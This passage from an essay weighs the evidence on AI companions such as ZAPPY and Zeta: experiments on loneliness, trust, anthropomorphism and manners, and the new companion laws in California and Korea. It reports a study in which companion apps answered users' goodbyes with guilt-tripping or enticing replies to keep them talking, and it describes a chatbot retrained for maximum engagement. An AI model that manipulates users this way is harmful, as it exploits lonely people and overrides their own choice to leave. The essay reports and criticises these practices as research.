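Zeta often presents two possible replies and asks the user to pick one. Scatter Lab uses the choices to retrain its model, so the replies become steadily more engaging. Zeta's product lead, Jung Ji-su, says that accuracy is beside the point and "unpredictability is what makes it fun", which is close to how Mistry described ZAPPY. Lee Chang-ho, a researcher at Korea's National Youth Policy Institute, asked what kinds of attachment teenagers form in a relationship "engineered for maximum engagement". Nothing comparable is known about ZAPPY, and TWO has not described training its characters this way, but the commercial incentive to do so is clear. Wrtn, another Korean AI storytelling company, was on track to pass $100 million in annual recurring revenue (Gordon, 2026, *Korean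 startup Wrtn is on track to pass $100M*). One of its investors partly attributed its appeal to "a bit of a loneliness epidemic", a problem Mistry had also identified in 2020.

California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026 and covers AI systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations, which seems to describe ZAPPY. Operators must make clear that the companion is an AI wherever a reasonable person might be misled, and must have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. If they know that a user is a minor, they must also remind the user to take a break at least every three hours and take steps to prevent sexually explicit content. Korea's AI Basic Act, also in force since January 2026, requires companies to tell users that a product runs on generative AI, but it does not single out companions,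 and the government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines. Korean regulators have already used privacy law to fine Scatter Lab 103 million won for training an earlier chatbot on private messages without explicit consent. When The Korea Herald reported on Zeta, no outside body in Korea gave AI chat apps age ratings like those for films, and Scatter Lab had set its 15+ standard itself. California's law exempts bots used only for customer service, so it would mostly not cover the avatars that Mistry wants to see greeting bank customers.

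## What critics and experiments say about human-like AI

ZAPPY's commercial incentives would matter less if artificial friends reliably helped people. Mistry's case rests on three testable claims: that AI companions relieve loneliness, that a human-like presence helps people connect with machines and trust them, and that human-like machines make people more humane. The critics of these claims write about human-like AI in general, not Mistry, and none of the experiments used NEON or ZAPPY.

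### Does an AI friend make people less lonely?

Mistry's claim about loneliness has experimental support. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) asked people how lonely they felt before and after a session with an AI companion, and compared the change with that of people who talked to another person, watched YouTube videos or did nothing. The companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to a person did, and more than watching videos. In a week-long experiment, 314 people talked to a companion based on GPT-4 for 15 minutes a day, and the conversations consistently reduced their loneliness.

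To find out why, the researchers compared an empathetic companion with an assistant that expressed no empathy and a bot that could do only basic tasks. The most important factor was whether users felt heard, meaning they thought the listener had taken in their words with attention, empathy and respect. Skill at conversation mattered less. People also expected less relief than they got, so some lonely people may be avoiding something that would help them.

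A 2026 trial at the University of British Columbia is less encouraging. According to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), Ruo-Ning Li, Elizabeth Dunn and colleagues randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to a daily activity for two weeks. Some texted a fellow student they didn't know, some chatted with "Sam", an AI friend designed to listen and validate feelings, and the rest wrote one sentence in a journal. Chatting with Sam eased loneliness no more than journaling did. Only the students who texted a person ended up less lonely, by about nine percent according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*.

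Sam did improve students' mood, which may help reconcile the two results. De Freitas and colleagues measured loneliness before and after conversations, whereas Li's team used a standard questionnaire at the start and again on day 15. A chat could improve someone's mood for an evening without changing how lonely they are two weeks later. The human partners also differed. De Freitas's participants talked to a stranger in a single session, while some of Li's students texted a fellow first-year, who could become a friend. Those students were the most likely to keep going after the study.

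*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review of the research, objects that the human pairs in the student trial had briefly met face to face beforehand, and that it is unclear whether Sam remembered earlier conversations. The second objection would appeal to Mistry, who saw memory as part of being a friend, but a larger trial suggests that memory would not have helped Sam much.

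For that trial, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, had 2,028 British adults talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They varied how hard it tried to befriend the user, as follows:

1. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers as it works. The researchers trained another list, called a steering vector, to shift those numbers towards friend-like behaviour.
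2. Adding the vector made the model joke, talk about "itself" and show interest in the user. Subtracting it made the model cold and formal.
3. By adding or subtracting different amounts, they made five versions of one model, from very distant to very friendly.
4. They assigned people to a version at random. They also randomised whether people discussed personal matters or politics, and whether the model could draw on earlier chats.

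After a month, neither the friendlier versions nor memory had made a detectable difference to emotional health or to social health, a combined measure of loneliness and social connection. For the friendlier versions, the difference in social health was 0.04 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from zero. People who had talked about personal matters had slightly worse emotional health than those who had talked about politics, by 0.06 standard deviations.

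Everyone in that comparison used a chatbot, so it shows the effect of making a chatbot friendlier but not the effect of using one at all. The 2025 trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI also had no group without a chatbot. Pattie Maes, Mistry's former doctoral supervisor, co-wrote the paper on it, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers randomly assigned 981 people to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice for four weeks, and to have open-ended, personal or non-personal conversations. They measured loneliness, socialising with real people, problematic use and emotional dependence, which means relying on an AI for emotional support so much that being without it causes distress or the reliance displaces other relationships.

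None of the assigned conditions had a significant effect on any of these. The engaging voice, the closest thing in the trial to the richer interaction Mistry wants, did no detectable good or harm. More alarmingly, people who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes. But the researchers did not randomise how much people used it beyond what the study required, so heavy use may have made people lonelier, or lonelier people may have used it more.

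Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, address the same problem over a much longer period. They surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a popular companion app, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained companionship predicted lower well-being, a link the researchers traced through reduced contact with other people. A year is closer to the timescale of a friendship than two weeks, but the researchers did not assign users to keep or drop their companions, and nearly two-thirds did not take the second survey.

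There is better evidence that AI can displace human contact, though it comes from AI used as a tool. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, paid 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants, about half for two weeks and the rest for one day. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, which also saw more people in person. Some participants asked relatives for recipes or brainstormed with colleagues instead of asking ChatGPT. The effect is small, and participants knew they had given up AI, so their expectations may account for some of it.

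Only 3.2% of the conversations the researchers collected concerned relationships or personal reflection. This complicates Mistry's contrast between the assistant that answers questions and the friend that relieves loneliness. Asking another person a question provides a bit of company, which people can lose when they ask a machine instead, even one without a face or a personality.

Mistry, though, was thinking mainly of old and isolated people, and Dunn agrees that companions might be valuable to them. The results for companion robots are mixed. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* describes a two-month study of 60 older people living alone, in which the 30 who had an AI care robot improved more than the others on loneliness, isolation and depression. *A five−case series of 18−month home use of a conversational companion robot* reports that another robot,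 the talking doll Hyodol, reduced depressive symptoms at three months, but that the benefit was gone by six. A housebound person may have no other company, so the student trial is a poor guide to what they would gain from a companion. I expect further testing to support the modest version of Mistry's claim, that a companion can make a lonely evening better.

### What happens when the user says goodbye

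De Freitas, who led the most favourable research on loneliness, has also studied how companion apps keep people talking. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) starts from the observation that people say goodbye to a companion, whereas they just close a weather app. Users said goodbye in 12% to 23% of the conversations in three datasets, and in more than half of the very long ones, so an app can often detect that a user is about to leave.

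The researchers had GPT-4o pose as a user in 1,200 brief chats across six popular companion apps and say goodbye at the end of each. ZAPPY was not one of the six apps. In 37% of cases, the character responded to the goodbye with a manipulative tactic. Some replies tried to make the user feel guilty ("You're leaving already?"), while others tempted the user with something, such as a selfie the character said it had taken that day.

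In experiments with 3,300 American adults, such replies increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. People stayed out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment. They also felt more manipulated and were more inclined to abandon the app, so the tactic may hurt the business in the long run.

This is consistent with the finding that companions can relieve loneliness. The same app can make someone feel heard for 15 minutes and then make it hard for them to go to bed, whereas a NEON that got tired would at least end the conversation itself.

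### Felt trust and deserved trust

Mistry wanted people to think of a machine as a friend because he expected this to create connection and respect. Critics worry that it will also lead people to trust the machine, whether or not it is trustworthy.

Felt trust is a person's readiness to believe or rely on someone, while deserved trust depends on whether the one being trusted is competent and acts in that person's interests. Among people, manner is a rough guide to whether trust is deserved, since a friend who remembers your troubles has usually spent years listening to them. A company can give an avatar the same manner without that history. The avatars Mistry imagines greeting bank customers could recommend a bad loan as warmly as a good one.

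The philosopher Daniel Dennett made the most sweeping criticism in *The Problem With Counterfeit People* (2023), where he accused companies that use AI to generate fake people of "an immoral act of vandalism" for which they should be liable. According to Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI*, he called such fakes "the most dangerous artifacts in human history" and wanted to outlaw making them. His reasons were partly political. In a passage reproduced in Splice Today's *I Am the Most Dangerous Artifact in Human History* (2024), he wrote that democracy depends on the informed consent of the governed, and he feared what the most powerful people, companies and governments could do with these fakes.

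One reply to Dennett is that a counterfeit has to pass for the real thing. STAR Labs promised never to hide that a NEON was virtual, and people who download ZAPPY know they are getting an AI. Dennett's argument applies better to Mistry's backup news anchor, because a viewer switching channels at 3 a.m. could easily take it for a person.

Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, thinks labels are not enough. In *Seemingly Conscious AI is Coming* (Suleyman, 2025), he argues that developers could soon combine existing techniques into a system that convinces people it is conscious. It would need fluent language, an empathetic personality, a long memory, claims about its own experiences, and apparent desires and goals. Users might know it was software and still believe it could suffer. Suleyman expects some of them to become dependent on it, and others to campaign for its rights at the expense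 of people and animals.

Suleyman's remedy is to build AI "for people; not to be a person". It should always present itself as an AI, and should not claim feelings such as shame or jealousy or win sympathy by saying that it suffers. He would also design in moments that break the illusion. He still wants to build a companion, and says he wants AI that "makes us more human", which is very nearly Mistry's phrase from 2012, but he would rule out a NEON that got tired or upset.

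In an IBM article, the AI ethics researcher Francesca Rossi saw merit in Suleyman's idea but pointed out that developers may add natural language, memory and empathy because each is useful. Together, these features give the impression of a conscious being, so avoiding that impression may mean giving up features that users value. Suleyman also assumes that these systems are not conscious. If one ever were, training it to deny having feelings would be a serious mistake.

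The trial by Kirk and colleagues gives some support to his worry about beliefs. After a month with the friendlier versions, people were 11 points more likely, on a 100-point scale, to say that AI seems conscious, and about 5 points more likely to believe that it is. Most still believed that it is not conscious.

*Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on whether human-like features make people trust a machine more. The 2,400 participants, from Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan and the United States, chatted with GPT-4o for about four minutes on everyday topics such as food, and knew that it was an AI. The researchers varied at random how it was presented and how sociable it was. The most human-like version had a name and a human emoji, wrote informally, varied its response speed, and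 was warm and curious about the user. The least human-like version had a robot emoji and kept to the facts.

To measure trust, the researchers used a game with real incentives, in which participants decided how many of 100 points to entrust to the chatbot. People found the most human-like version more human and wrote more messages to it, but they entrusted it with almost the same number of points. This may be because they did not think it was more competent or intelligent. Results varied by country. Brazilians reported more trust in the human-like chatbot, while the Japanese reported less trust in one of the human-like versions. In India, people did not find the human-like versions significantly more human.

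An earlier study by the same team covered ten countries, including South Korea, where Mistry launched ZAPPY. Koreans, like Americans, Germans and Japanese, found the chatbot less human-like than Indians did. Asked what had made it seem human or not, participants across the ten countries most often mentioned the flow of the conversation, whether it understood their perspective, and how quickly it replied. NEON's makers had started with the face, but the chatbot had none, so these answers don't show that faces are unimportant.

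Talking about food for four minutes is also a mild test of trust. In the month-long British trial, people using the friendlier versions felt about 10 points more understood on a 100-point scale and relied on the AI slightly more, by 2.7 points. Reliance meant wanting to discuss problems with the AI, acting on its advice or using information it gave. Yet they did not rate it as any more helpful. This would be consistent with a gap between how much people trust the AI and how much trust it deserves, but helpfulness ratings are opinions and don't establish how good the advice was.

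The friendlier versions also became less appealing with time. Their lead in engagement ratings shrank from 11 points to 4 over 20 sessions, while users became sadder when conversations ended. Across all versions, 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. Kirk and colleagues estimated that for every 23 people who used a friendly version instead of a distant one, one more would develop this pattern.

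In Mistry's defence, people can trust an AI too little as well as too much. A nervous patient might ignore sound advice in a plain text box but accept it from a gentle, human-like face. This helps the patient because the advice is sound, but a human-like face does not make advice more reliable.

### Do manners carry over?

Mistry's boldest claim, prompted by his worry about his daughter's shouting at Alexa, was that human-like machines would improve the people who use them.

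Many parents share the worry. *Alexa doesn't have that many feelings* (2023), a study of children and smart speakers, points out that these devices work just as well when people address them rudely. Amazon responded to parents' concerns with a "magic word" feature that rewards children for asking politely. This is a much simpler remedy than an artificial human, and it doesn't require the child to believe that Alexa has feelings. The study also suggests that children may think voice assistants deserve less respectful language than people do. If so, a child who is rude to a smart speaker may still be polite to people.

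*Do AI Voices Learn Social Nuances?* (2025) explains that research since the 1990s has found that people apply social rules to computers. Mistry's argument also requires that how people treat machines affects how they treat each other, which this finding does not show. Both works raise a concern about children, but neither reports a measured effect.

The closest evidence comes from a study of 183 adults. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned them to chat with the companion Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Replika had no significant overall effect on their social health or relationships. But the more people anthropomorphised it, the more they said it had affected their dealings with family and friends. The researchers mainly measured the size of this effect, regardless of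 whether it was helpful or harmful. They also did not randomise how human Replika seemed, and people who wanted company more tended to see it as more human.

Guingrich and Graziano cite an experiment by Kim and McGill that suggests the opposite of what Mistry predicted. People who watched a video of a robot dancing were afterwards more willing to condone inhumane treatment of service workers than people who watched it move objects. Perhaps seeing human qualities in machines leads people to think of other people as more machine-like. Watching a video is very different from living with a NEON, but Mistry offered no comparable evidence for his prediction.

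None of these studies added a face to a voice assistant and then measured how its users treated other people. Researchers could test this directly by giving some families an assistant with a face and others the same assistant without one, then recording how the children asked their parents and siblings for things.

The best support for Mistry's idea comes from the student trial in which the chatbot failed to reduce loneliness. The chatbot, Sam, expressed more empathy than the human partners, but students were more likely to respond in kind to a person. Li told UBC that with a chatbot "you never have the chance to give something back", and suggested that giving support may be part of what makes people feel less lonely. A NEON with moods and limits would at least have called for some consideration from its user. Nobody knows whether being considerate to software that cannot suffer would have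 the same benefit, and Mistry never released a NEON that could have been used to test this.
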